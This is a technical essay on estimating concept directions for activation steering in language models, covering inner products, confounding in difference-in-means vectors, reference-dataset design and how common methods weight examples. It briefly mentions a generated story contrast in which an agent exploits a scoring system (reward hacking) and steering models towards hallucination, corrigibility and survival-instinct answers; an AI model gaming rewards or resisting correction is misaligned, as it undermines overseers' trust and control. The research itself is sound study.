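Computing cosine similarity and projecting one direction out of another both require an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number and thereby defines lengths and angles. Averaging and subtracting feature vectors do not. The usual dot product is one inner product, but training a language model gives no reason to prefer it over others.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that a language model's predictions don't determine the angles between its concept directions. The model represents the context as one vector and each possible next word as another, and the probabilities of the next words depend only on the dot products between the context vector and the word vectors. Applying an invertible linear transformation to all the word vectors and a compensating one to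 the context vectors leaves every prediction the same, but it can change the angles between concept directions.

Angles between concept vectors are meaningful only relative to a stated inner product. In the running example, suppose we transform each feature vector (a, b) to (a + b, b) and have the readout undo the transformation, so that the outputs stay the same. The directions of tone and legal subject matter, (2, 0) and (0, 3), become (2, 0) and (3, 3), so the angle between them drops from 90 to 45 degrees. The difference in means, (2, 1.8), becomes (3.8, 1.8), and its angle to the correct vector shrinks from 42 to about 25 degrees. The estimate is still just as wrong, because it includes the same 60% of the shift from non-legal to legal.

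Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product so that causally separable concepts are at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely regardless of the other's value. English versus French and male versus female qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English versus French and English versus Russian do not, since a word cannot be French and Russian at once.

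To find such an inner product, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that a random word is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They specify the vocabulary and not ordinary text because concepts that can vary freely may still be correlated in what people write. Under this assumption, and if enough separable concepts exist to span the space, one suitable choice is

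⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ w,

where γ is the vector of a random word and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. For example, let word vectors vary independently and equally along (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The inner product of (1, 0) and (1, 1) is then 1 − 1 = 0, so the two directions count as perpendicular even though the ordinary angle between them is 45 degrees. The assumptions leave some freedom in the choice, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for settling it.

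Park and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, estimating each direction from pairs of words that differ in that concept. Most pairs of concept directions were close to perpendicular under the new inner product, and many of the exceptions involved related concepts, such as several about verbs. Moving the context vector in the direction from male to female raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king", but left the probability of "King" relative to "king" about the same. These results are good evidence for using the new inner product at the final layer, where the model takes the dot product of the context vector with each word vector. The paper does not address intermediate layers, so using the same matrix there is an extrapolation.

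Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, object that perfect separation is often impossible. A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents three independent concepts in two dimensions, no inner product can make all three perpendicular. Even when they are spaced as widely as possible, neighbouring lines are only 60 degrees apart, so a step of length one along any of them changes the reading on each of the others by half a unit. Gao and colleagues argue this overlap is one reason the same steering vector succeeds on some inputs and fails on others.

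The mathematics is right, but it rules out only exact separation. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more than d *nearly* perpendicular directions, which is also what Park and colleagues observed. Overlap makes a concept harder to read, because a dot product with its vector picks up some of the other concepts. But the effect of changing a concept is well defined whether or not its vector is perpendicular to the others. A causal inner product does not remove confounding. It changes the measured angle between (2, 1.8) and (2, 0), but the difference in means is still (2, 1.8).

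### Recovering linear concepts from data

So far φ has been the activations of an existing model. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, ask when data alone are enough to find a representation in which chosen concepts are linear. They suppose that each input x comes from a hidden vector u through an unknown function, x = f(u). An elementary concept is a direction a, and its value for an input is the dot product a·u. For instance, the hidden vectors of all pictures with the same intensity of red lie on one flat surface.

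The researcher has one unfiltered dataset and several filtered ones, each containing inputs for which one or more concepts are close to given values. Rajendran and colleagues prove that the concepts are recoverable under these conditions:

- The function f is smooth and never maps two hidden vectors to the same input.
- No concept direction is a combination of the others.
- The filter selects on a noisy reading of the concepts, with Gaussian noise.
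- The filtered datasets vary enough in which concepts they select on and at what values.
- For every two concepts, some dataset selects on the first without selecting on the second.

Recovering the concepts here means finding each one's value for every input, up to a change of scale and zero point. Typically, n + 2 datasets are enough to recover n concepts. For five concepts, about seven datasets are enough even if the hidden vector has 1,000 dimensions, whereas most earlier results would require around 1,000 datasets. In simulations with two to four concepts, the recovered values explained 94 to 99% of the variance in the true ones.

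The filtered datasets are observational, so other properties of the texts can be confounded with tone. In the running example, a filter for formal texts returns a set that is 80% legal, and its mean still differs from that of the casual texts by (2, 1.8). The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the filter depends only on a text's tone. The chance that the filter keeps a text then varies only with the first coordinate, which identifies that coordinate as the measure of tone. The assumption fails if the people labelling the texts treat legal vocabulary as a sign of formality. Even when it holds, the theorem provides a way to measure a text's tone, not an estimate of how changing the tone would change φ.

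For language models, Rajendran and colleagues assume that training has already produced a suitable representation. They consider steering LLaMA towards truthful answers with the average difference between the activations of true and false answers to the same questions. They argue that if the pairs are diverse, differences unrelated to truth should cancel out. This is plausible for differences that go in either direction at random, but if the true answers were consistently longer, the effect of length would remain however many pairs the researcher added.

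They also tried giving more weight to pairs that resemble the current question, so that the steering vector depends on the input. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the fixed vector and 25.7% without steering. The gain was small, and the method disturbed the model's other predictions more than the fixed vector did.

### Kernels and input-dependent directions

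Transforming the activations before averaging them is a more systematic way to let the direction vary. A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity of two activation vectors and equals the dot product of their transformed versions, which the researcher never has to compute. In *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) take the difference in means in this transformed space. They score an activation x by its average similarity to the examples with the concept, minus its average similarity to those without it, and steer by moving x in the direction that raises the score fastest.

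If the kernel is the ordinary dot product, this direction is the difference in means for every x. Their main choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where similarity decreases with distance at a rate set by σ. With this kernel, the direction depends on x, because each example with the concept pulls x towards itself and each example without it pushes x away, with nearby examples weighted more heavily.

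Suppose the reference set contains one noise-free text from each of the four cells in the table with the interaction, and σ = 2. For a casual legal text at (0, 3), the kernel method moves the features along (0.56, 0.71), which is 12 degrees from the true effect of (2, 4). The average vector, (2, 2), is 18 degrees off. For a casual non-legal text at (0, 0), the method moves the features along (1.22, −0.96), which is 38 degrees from the true effect of (2, 0), compared with 45 for the average. The kernel method does somewhat better in both cases, but it also pushes the non-legal text further from law, which formal tone does not do. This happens because the method moves the features away from the casual legal text in the reference set. An input-dependent direction leads towards regions where examples of the concept are common, which may not be where the same text would land if someone rewrote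 it.

Abdullaev and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2-9B, under instructions that discouraged the behaviour they were steering towards. With the method, the probability of the answer matching the behaviour was 55% for hallucination and 43% for corrigibility, compared with 44% and 34% with ordinary steering. Neither method had much effect on sycophancy or survival instinct. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only 50 test questions per behaviour.

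Kernels can also detect effects that averages miss. If a concept moves half of all texts by (2, 0) and the other half by (−2, 0), the difference in means is zero, but a Gaussian kernel still detects the change in distribution. This sensitivity doesn't reduce the problem of confounding, because with enough data the kernel will detect any difference between the two reference sets, including a difference in their share of legal texts.

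Recursive Feature Machines, which Beaglehole and colleagues use to find concept vectors, learn the kernel from the labels. The method starts with a kernel that treats all directions alike and fits a predictor of the concept. It then computes the predictor's gradient at each training example, the direction in which a small change in the activations would change the prediction most. Multiplying each gradient by its transpose and averaging gives a matrix that is large in the directions that most affect the prediction. The kernel uses this matrix to measure distance in the next round, and the process repeats. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final matrix, the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive on average.

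The predictor is nonlinear, but the result is again one fixed vector per layer, unlike the changing directions of Kernelized Activation Steering. Beaglehole and colleagues needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. For hallucination detection with Llama-3.1-8B, combining these predictors across layers gave 93.8% accuracy on one benchmark and 68.4% on another, compared with 93.5% and 61.4% for logistic regression combined in the same way. These results measure prediction rather than the concept's causal effect. When the signal for tone is noisy, legal subject matter helps to predict formality, so the predictor will use it and the vector will include it. The gradient also measures how the predicted label responds to the features, whereas the interventional concept vector measures how the features respond to the concept.

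### How flexible a map can be

If φ can be any transformation of the activations, a researcher can make almost any concept look simple. In the extreme case, φ could look up each text's label and return (1, 0) for formal texts and (0, 0) for casual ones. The effect of tone would then be (1, 0) for every text, with no interactions, but the researcher would learn nothing about the model from this result.

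*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this objection for causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. A researcher uses an alignment map to match each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations, copies that part from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper shows that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm fits any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output is reachable from every layer.

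Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem. One task was completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. With a flexible map, the results of the swaps matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time, even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The flexible maps failed on names that had not appeared in training, which suggests they had partly memorised the names. Results with linear maps reflected the models' real abilities more closely, and they advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the concept is linear.

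Linearity is only a partial safeguard, though. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even if a network and an algorithm agree exactly under every matching intervention, this may not reveal where the network represents each variable.

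The objection is strongest against maps that a researcher fits until the desired structure appears. It is weak against raw activations at a layer and position chosen in advance, because such a φ does not depend on the concept labels. A Gaussian kernel with a preset σ is nearly as safe. A Recursive Feature Machine learns from the labels, so its vectors need testing on texts, and preferably subjects, not used in the fitting. Raw activations are the better default. A nonlinear map's extra flexibility is justified mainly when the concept's effect clearly differs between groups of texts and no better definition of the concept removes the difference.

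## Building the reference dataset

For a given feature map, the difference in means depends only on which texts are in the two averages. The four common sources of texts require different assumptions to interpret that difference as an effect of the concept.

| Source of examples | What the design secures | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text, labelled afterwards | Realistic texts | Nothing influences both the concept and the features, or the researcher has measured everything that does |
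| Minimal pairs written by people | Both groups share the originals' subjects and facts | The editors changed only the concept |
| Pairs written by a language model | Both groups share whatever the prompt fixes | The two versions differ only in the concept |
| Texts with a randomly assigned concept | Properties settled before the assignment differ between the groups only by chance | The writers comply, and the instruction changes nothing but the concept and its consequences |

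### Random assignment

Labelled natural text often exists already, but its tone may be correlated with its subject. This is true of the 100 texts in the running example, whose difference in means is (2, 1.8) instead of (2, 0). If researchers have recorded every confounder, they can correct for them by weighting the texts, but they cannot tell from the data whether they have missed one.

With random assignment, plain averages are enough to estimate the effect of the concept. Suppose 100 contributors have chosen their subjects, 50 of them law, and a random draw then assigns half of all the contributors to write formally and the other half casually. The draw doesn't depend on the subject, so the formal texts are a fair sample of what all 100 people would have written under that instruction. The average of φ over the formal texts estimates E[φ | do(C=1)], and the average over the casual texts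 estimates E[φ | do(C=0)]. This works even if there are confounders that nobody has thought of.

The groups can still differ by chance. With 50 texts in each, the shares of legal texts typically differ by about 10 percentage points, which moves the second coordinate up or down by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. Unlike the error of 1.8, this error shrinks as the number of texts grows. Drawing separately among the legal and non-legal contributors removes it, because each combination of tone and subject then has exactly 25 texts.

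Language models make random assignment easy. A researcher can draw a subject and a tone independently and prompt a model to write the text, but the model may not follow the prompt. Suppose the researcher requests a formal tone for 25 legal and 25 non-legal texts, and the model writes all the legal ones formally but ten of the non-legal ones casually. The estimate then depends on what the researcher does with those ten texts.

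| Treatment of the ten failures | Estimated vector |
|---|---|
| Keep them in the formal group | (1.6, 0) |
| Discard them | (2, 0.375) |
| Move them to the casual group | (2, 0.625) |

Discarding failures as a quality check brings the confounding back, because it leaves the formal group 62.5% legal. Keeping every text in its assigned group makes the vector 20% too short but preserves its direction, if tone has the same effect in both subjects. Medical statisticians analyse trials by assigned treatment for much the same reason.

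The researcher must also decide whether to include the instruction in the input. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares activations taken from the prompt alone, from the prompt with an answer, and from the answer alone. One of its prompts tells the model to answer in an emoji-heavy style. Activations from that prompt show how a request for emojis affects the model, while activations from the answer alone show how text full of emojis affects it.

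### Minimal pairs and imperfect edits

If an edit changes only the concept, subtracting the original's feature vector from the edited version's cancels everything else, including properties that nobody has recorded. Averaging these differences over such minimal pairs is therefore enough to estimate the concept's effect, even without random assignment.

The average depends on which texts the editors start from. In the earlier example with an interaction, formal tone adds (2, 4) to a legal text and (2, 0) to any other. If editors rewrite only the 50 casual texts, of which 10 are legal, the average is (2, 0.8). If they rewrite only the 50 formal texts, of which 40 are legal, it is (2, 3.2). Rewriting all 100 gives (2, 2), which is the interventional concept vector for the whole set.

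Real edits often change other properties too. If the effects add, the average over pairs is then the effect of the concept plus, for each other property, its effect multiplied by its average change. The error of 1.8 arose in the same way, but its source was the link between subject and tone, whereas here the source is the editor's habits.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) shows the result in an image generator. Ekin and Gandelsman steer the generator by adding a vector to the encoded prompt, which they compute from contrasting prompts written by a language model. When the prompts for age contrasted a young woman with an old man, moving along the vector changed the person's apparent gender as well as their age. Ekin and Gandelsman then asked for balanced pairs, such as "young person" and "old person",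 and averaged only the vectors of the tokens that express age. The new vector separated age from gender better. Their evidence is a set of sample images, and they made both changes at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Balancing the pairs is the safer change, because a text encoder can mix information from "man" into its vector for "old".

Some side effects come from the editing itself. Suppose a language model leaves traces of its own style in every text it rewrites, and these traces add 1 to a third coordinate. If it turns human-written casual texts into formal ones, the average difference, formal minus casual, is (2, 0, 1). If it turns human-written formal texts into casual ones, the average difference is (2, 0, −1). An equal mix of both kinds of edit gives (2, 0, 0). Having the model write both versions from scratch also works, since both then contain the traces.

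Neither precaution helps when the side effect depends on the tone, for example when the formal version is always longer. A large team of human editors has a modest advantage here because their individual habits partly cancel out, while a single language model may repeat the same habit in every pair.

### A thousand vectors from paired stories

Scherbakov and colleagues generated their story pairs from one- or two-sentence descriptions of the 1,036 contrasts. In the contrast between "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking", for example, one agent works towards the intended goal while another exploits the scoring system. A language model invented a setup, then wrote two stories from it, one for each side of the contrast. They crossed every contrast with five languages, ten genres, ten setups and two story-writing models, which gave 1,000 stories per side.

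This design prevents language, genre and setup from influencing which side a story expresses. Other factors can still differ between the two stories, because the prompt can ask for stories that differ only in the concept but cannot guarantee them. If the honest characters also tend to speak more calmly, for example, the vector for honesty will include calmness. Scherbakov and colleagues' claim that the design holds all other factors constant by construction is therefore too strong.

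One of their tests suggests that such side effects, or something like them, are substantial. They computed each vector separately from each writing model's stories. The two versions had a median cosine similarity of about 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees. Chance explains little of this gap, since two random halves of the stories gave vectors only about 6 degrees apart. Either the two models have different habits when they write such pairs, or the concepts have different effects in the texts each model writes.

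Classification did not reveal the difference, because a vector from one model's stories still ranked a concept story above an opposite story from the other model more than 99% of the time. Two vectors can classify texts almost equally well and still give different estimates of what the concept changes.

### What to compare the concept with

A text that is not formal might be casual, neutral, or anything else, and each choice of negative examples gives a different vector. Suppose a third coordinate rises whenever a text is noticeably formal or casual. Compared with neutral text on the same subject, formal tone adds (1.2, 0, 0.5) and casual tone adds (−0.8, 0, 0.5).

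| Comparison | Vector |
|---|---|
| Formal minus casual | (2, 0, 0) |
| Formal minus neutral | (1.2, 0, 0.5) |
| Average of formal and casual, minus neutral | (0.2, 0, 0.5) |

All three are correct, but for different changes. The first describes making casual text formal, the second making neutral text formal, and the third mostly measures how conspicuous the tone is.

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares vectors of the first and third kinds for sentiment, political leaning and depression. The paper calls the difference between opposite poles "unipolar", because that vector pushes towards one pole, and the average of both poles minus a neutral baseline "bipolar". Its method replaces the vector with a conceptor, a matrix that preserves the directions in which activations from both poles are strong and damps the rest. The paper estimates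 each concept's conceptor from 100 sentence pairs.

On Gemma-2-2B, the vector from negative to positive sentiment beat the unsteered model on 64% of positive prompts and 16% of negative ones. The reversed vector did so on 21% of positive prompts and 72% of negative ones, and the conceptor on 76% and 48%. A vector meant to capture the change from negative to positive should weaken negative sentiment, so the imbalance in the vectors' scores is not evidence of a faulty estimate. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues count it against the unipolar vectors, and it is a drawback for a user who wants to intensify whatever sentiment the prompt already has.

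The bipolar vector barely worked. On 500 new prompts, it won 56% of sentiment comparisons, where 50% means no net effect, while the conceptor won 68%. Based on the third row of the table, this may be because averaging the two poles cancels most of the direction that separates them.

They also report that, for sentiment in the Gemma models, the ten main directions of the pooled activations contain at least 95% of the squared length of the difference between the poles, compared with about 10% for the ten main directions of either pole alone. This gap is partly arithmetic, because pooling two groups whose means differ by Δ adds a variance of ‖Δ‖²/4 along Δ. Still, examples of one pole alone give little information about the direction that leads to the other.

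Many concepts have no opposite. *Steering Awareness* (2025) records the activation for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracts the mean activation for 152 neutral words. This works for topics, where "absent" can reasonably mean "some other topic". One can also subtract the average of related concepts, but then the result depends on which concepts are chosen. Scherbakov and colleagues point out that if most emotions on a list are negative, subtracting the average of the others from calm gives a vector that largely measures pleasant against unpleasant feeling.

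Random text is the cheapest negative, and Kim and colleagues used it for their original concept activation vectors. If a share p of the random texts have the concept, the difference is

μ₁ − (pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = (1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean features with and without the concept. In the running example half of all texts are formal, so formal minus random is (1, 0.9), exactly half of (2, 1.8). The direction is unchanged, confounding included. This holds only if both sets come from the same population. If the formal texts come from a court archive and the random ones from the web, everything that distinguishes the two sources enters the vector.

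For a concept with a natural opposite, the best default is to compare texts that express the concept with texts that express its opposite on matched subjects, because the comparison cancels what the two sets have in common. Neutral text is better when the researcher wants to know what happens when the concept appears in ordinary text.

### Answer letters, labels and likely answers

Multiple-choice questions can provide minimal pairs. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes a procedure in which the two texts share a prompt and differ only in the answer, "(A)" or "(B)", one of which exhibits the behaviour. The researcher records the activation at the letter. If "(A)" always marks the behaviour, the vector also contains the difference between the two letters. Using each letter for the behaviour in half the pairs cancels that difference on average.

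*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng et al., 2026) tested vectors from a dataset with a fixed answer key. The dataset drew mainly on NormBank, which labels behaviours in particular circumstances as taboo, normal or expected. Each pair shared a setting and a behaviour but differed in other circumstances, so the subject matter was well controlled. But A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and the researchers took the activations just before the answer. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters in new questions.

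Under the original key, steering raised the target answer relative to the alternative by 4.63 on a log scale, a factor of about 100. Under the five other keys, it raised the letter that had originally stood for the target by 3.00 to 4.13, while the effect on the target meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. The vector's component along directions that strongly affect the choice of letter contained 15.4% of the vector's squared length but accounted for 96.3% of the letter effect. Removing this component did not make the vector's effect follow the meaning any better.

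The pattern had exceptions. In a larger test that also varied the order of the options and the type of identifier, the Qwen model followed the meaning more than the letter. Meaning also outweighed the letter overall on Social Chemistry 101, a set of moral judgements about actions.

The letter is a mediator here. The circumstances determine whether the behaviour is expected, and under a fixed key this determines which letter the model prepares to give. The vector may be a correct total effect for prompts with that key but useless for prompts with other keys. Gao and colleagues found that taking the activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appear, cut the letter effect by 98.3%. Researchers who need the later position can extract vectors under all six keys and average them, so that each meaning is paired with each letter equally often.

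A label can also be a confounder. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos studied Llama-3.2-1B, which almost always recognised when one statement followed from another but missed all 4,957 contradictions. The type of question thus determined both whether the model succeeded and much of what its activations contained. Steering with the difference between its activations on successes and failures raised accuracy on contradictions to 100%. But on 500 questions of the kind the model could already answer, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 wrongly labelled as contradictions. With vectors built from a more natural dataset, MNLI, accuracy on such questions fell to 35.4%.

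Adding the vector only at the final answer token produced the whole improvement, while adding it only during the model's written reasoning produced none. This is strong evidence that the vector changed the answer label instead of the reasoning. A control with shuffled success and failure labels is harder to interpret. Its vector also turned every answer into "contradiction", although shuffling should make the expected difference zero. The direction between the two answers may dominate the variation in these activations, in which case a small chance imbalance would point along it. The imbalance's small size would not have weakened the effect, because the researchers rescaled the vector to a fixed length before adding it.

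Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the success and failure groups by answer class. This is generally the right remedy, but it was impossible for this model, which identified no contradictions correctly. The success group therefore had no examples from that class, so the data lacked overlap, which requires examples both with and without the concept at every value of the confounders.

Even with balanced classes, correctness may be confounded with likelihood, because correct answers tend to be those the model already finds likely. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They selected 80 question pairs in which the model strongly preferred the correct answer and 80 in which it strongly preferred a wrong one. For each set, they subtracted the activations for wrong answers from those for correct answers and averaged the differences. In a two-dimensional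 projection, the two resulting vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, although "correct" was the positive label in both sets.

They also trained a classifier on pairs of *wrong* answers to predict which one was more likely under Qwen2.5-7B. The classifier then chose the correct answer to 78% of a set of school science questions, compared with 50% when they ranked the answers by average token log-probability. These results show that a correct-minus-wrong dataset cannot isolate a direction for correctness unless the two answers are about equally likely under the model. They do not prove that models lack such a direction, because the reversal comes from extreme cases and a projection can exaggerate it.

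### Question format and language

A vector can also encode the format of a whole dataset. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals. Each prompt gives several examples of a relation and leaves the last one unfinished. The study used 50 prompts per relation in each of three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice.

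For each relation, they built function vectors by summing the average outputs of a few attention heads, which move information between token positions. They chose the heads whose outputs best restored the right answer when copied into a scrambled prompt. For the same relation, a vector built from open-ended questions was nearly at right angles to one built from multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

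Steering showed this mixture. One prompt combined antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without steering, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised that probability by 56 percentage points. The antonym vector from French prompts raised the probabilities of "su" and "dou", the beginnings of French words for "sweet", by 31 and 27 points. The antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

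A function vector is computed without negative examples, so it keeps whatever its prompts share, including their format. Subtracting the vector for another relation in the same format would cancel a constant contribution from the format, but not an interaction between format and relation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against averaging positive examples alone, and weaker evidence against differences in means. Scherbakov and colleagues placed the same stories in five prompt templates, using the same template for both sides of each pair. The resulting vectors were very similar across templates, with average cosines from 0.90 to 0.98, and formality was among the most stable concepts. But they varied only the text around the stories, which is a milder change than turning an open question into multiple choice.

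Opiełka and colleagues also built vectors from heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in different formats. These vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points for the English, French and multiple-choice prompts. They generalised better across formats but usually steered less strongly when the formats matched. In all four models, the five best heads by one criterion did not overlap with the five best by the other. A researcher who wants one vector for several formats should include every format in both groups, in equal proportions.

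### How many examples

More examples reduce only the error due to chance. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analysed this error for a fixed set of concept examples and N random ones. For the difference in means, the variances of the vector's coordinates add up to

tr(Σ)/N,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the random examples' features and tr(Σ) is the sum of its diagonal entries. Doubling N halves the variance, and halving the typical error takes four times as many examples. Experiments with 10 to 300 random examples, on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text, followed the 1/N pattern approximately.

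They recommend using the difference in means with as many random examples (N) as the budget allows. For TCAV scores, averaging the scores from several runs with a modest N works better. The variance of a single score often stops falling as N grows, because sensitivities near zero keep switching sign however precise the vector becomes, while the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

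The formula treats the concept examples as fixed. If they are also a sample, of size n, they contribute a term of their own:

tr(Σ₁)/n + tr(Σ₀)/N.

Concept sets in Broden, a widely used image collection, contain about 50 examples on average. With n = 50 concept examples and equal spread in both groups, raising the number of reference examples, N, from 50 to 200 cuts the total variance by 37.5%. An unlimited N would cut it by only 50%, and any further reduction requires more concept examples.

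Using minimal pairs can reduce the number of texts needed. In the running example, suppose the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate. With 50 randomly assigned texts per group, differences in subject add 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 to the variance of the second coordinate, so the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 3.25/50) ≈ 0.36. With 50 minimal pairs, the effect of subject cancels within each pair, and the standard error is √(2/50) = 0.2. Reaching the same standard error without pairs would take about 163 texts per group.

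Using the stories of Scherbakov and colleagues, a vector built from 8 stories per side ranked a new concept story above an opposite one 81 to 93% of the time, depending on the model. But two vectors built from separate samples of that size had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. Good classification therefore doesn't show that the direction is stable.

The 1/N rule predicts this improvement. If two independent estimates of a vector v each have total variance V, their cosine is roughly ‖v‖²/(‖v‖² + V). A cosine of 0.43 at 8 stories implies that V is about 1.33 times ‖v‖². At 128 stories, V should be a sixteenth as large, which gives a cosine of 0.92. At 500 stories, the predicted cosine is 0.98, but the observed cosine was higher, at 0.994 to 0.995. Pairing probably explains the difference, because the larger samples kept matched stories together while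 the smaller ones drew each side independently.

A small pilot can thus indicate how many examples a concept needs. Concepts whose two sides used similar words, such as loyalty and betrayal or truthfulness and lying, needed more stories before their vectors stabilized. But at 500 stories per side, chance accounted for about 6 degrees of disagreement between vectors, while changing the model that wrote the stories accounted for about 30. Stories from a third model would then be more informative than thousands more from the first two.

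## How standard methods weight the reference examples

Two researchers who start from the same reference dataset can still get different concept vectors, because methods differ in how much each example counts. The common ones all produce a weighted sum of feature vectors,

v = Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight on example i. Suppose that every text in the running example also has the same constant offset k in its features. The sum then splits into four parts:

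v = (Σ wᵢ) k + (Σ wᵢCᵢ) (2, 0) + (Σ wᵢZᵢ) (0, 3) + Σ wᵢεᵢ,

where εᵢ is the noise in text i. To recover (2, 0), the weights must total 0 over all the texts, 1 over the formal texts and 0 over the texts about law. The difference in means puts 1/50 on each formal text and −1/50 on each casual one. These weights total 0 overall and 1 over the formal texts, but over the texts about law they total 40/50 − 10/50 = 0.6. This adds 0.6 × (0, 3) = (0, 1.8), which is the whole of the error. Weights based on the propensity, the probability that a text is formal given its subject, aim to bring that 0.6 down to zero.

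The noise averages out if the weights depend only on the labels. If the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, it adds Σ wᵢ² to the variance of each coordinate of the estimated direction. This is 0.04 for the difference in means over 100 texts split evenly between the two labels, and 2 for a single contrast pair with weights of 1 and −1. The direction from a single pair also includes every other difference between the two texts.

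### Weights of the common methods

| Method | Weight on each example | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Single contrast pair | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| Difference in means | 1/n₁ with the concept, −1/n₀ without | 0 |
| Ridge regression | entries of (K + λI)⁻¹(t − t̄) | 0 |
| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | (tᵢ − pᵢ)/λ | 0 |
| Support vector machine | αᵢ with the concept, −αᵢ without | 0 |
| First principal component of pair differences | cⱼ and −cⱼ for the two texts in pair j | 0 |
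| Mean of the examples with the concept | 1/n₁ with the concept, 0 without | 1 |

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of examples with and without the concept, tᵢ is the label of example i (1 or 0), t̄ is the average label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on long vectors. The three classifiers' example weights sum to zero only if the classifiers have an unpenalized intercept, a constant term in the prediction.

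Weights that sum to zero remove the offset k, because k enters the weighted sum multiplied by Σ wᵢ. The mean of the examples with the concept has weights that sum to 1, so it keeps the whole offset. Making the weights sum to zero does not address confounding, which depends on how the weights are distributed across subjects.

Ridge regression predicts the label from the features, choosing v to minimise the sum of squared errors plus λ times the squared length of v. At the minimum, each example's weight is its residual, the label minus the prediction, divided by λ. Solving for the residuals gives the formula in the table, where the kernel matrix K contains the dot products between all pairs of centred feature vectors. The inverse matrix in the formula reduces the weight of examples that resemble many others with the same label, because the regression already predicts their labels well.

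Logistic regression behaves similarly, with pᵢ as the predicted probability that example i has the concept. A formal text that the classifier rates 99% likely to be formal gets a weight of 0.01/λ, while one that it rates 20% likely gets 0.8/λ, which is 80 times as much. A support vector machine finds a boundary with a wide margin on either side and sets αᵢ to zero for every example on the correct side beyond the margin, so only borderline and misclassified examples affect the vector.

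In confounded data, the hard examples tend to be those that break the correlation. With a very small penalty, ridge regression on the running example leaves an average residual of 0.17 for a formal text about law and 0.40 for a formal text on another subject. Texts about law therefore get 62% of the weight among formal texts, instead of 80%. Among casual texts, their share rises from 20% to 38%. The difference between these shares is 0.246 instead of 0.6, so the vector points along (2, 3 × 0.246) = (2, 0.74). Because the noise has the same variance in both coordinates, it shortens this vector without changing its direction.

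The size of this apparent partial correction for confounding depends on settings that have nothing to do with tone. With λ = 100, the direction is (2, 1.05). As λ grows, all the predictions approach the average label, the weights within each group become equal, and the direction approaches the difference in means.

### Detecting a concept and describing its effect

Linear discriminant analysis gives the same direction as ridge regression without a penalty. It multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix. In the running example, the first coordinate has a within-group variance of 1, all from noise. The second has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 2.44, because each group also mixes legal and non-legal texts. The direction is (2/1, 1.8/2.44) = (2, 0.74). This direction gives the widest gap of any direction between the average scores of formal and casual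 texts, relative to the spread of scores within each group.

| Direction | Angle from the true effect | Gap between groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant, (2, 0.74) | 20° | 2.31 |
| Difference in means, (2, 1.8) | 42° | 2.10 |
| True effect of tone, (2, 0) | 0° | 2.00 |

Of the three vectors, the true effect is the worst at detecting tone. A text's subject helps predict its tone in these data, so a vector that excludes subject separates the groups less well. Good detection is therefore no evidence that a vector describes the effect of tone.

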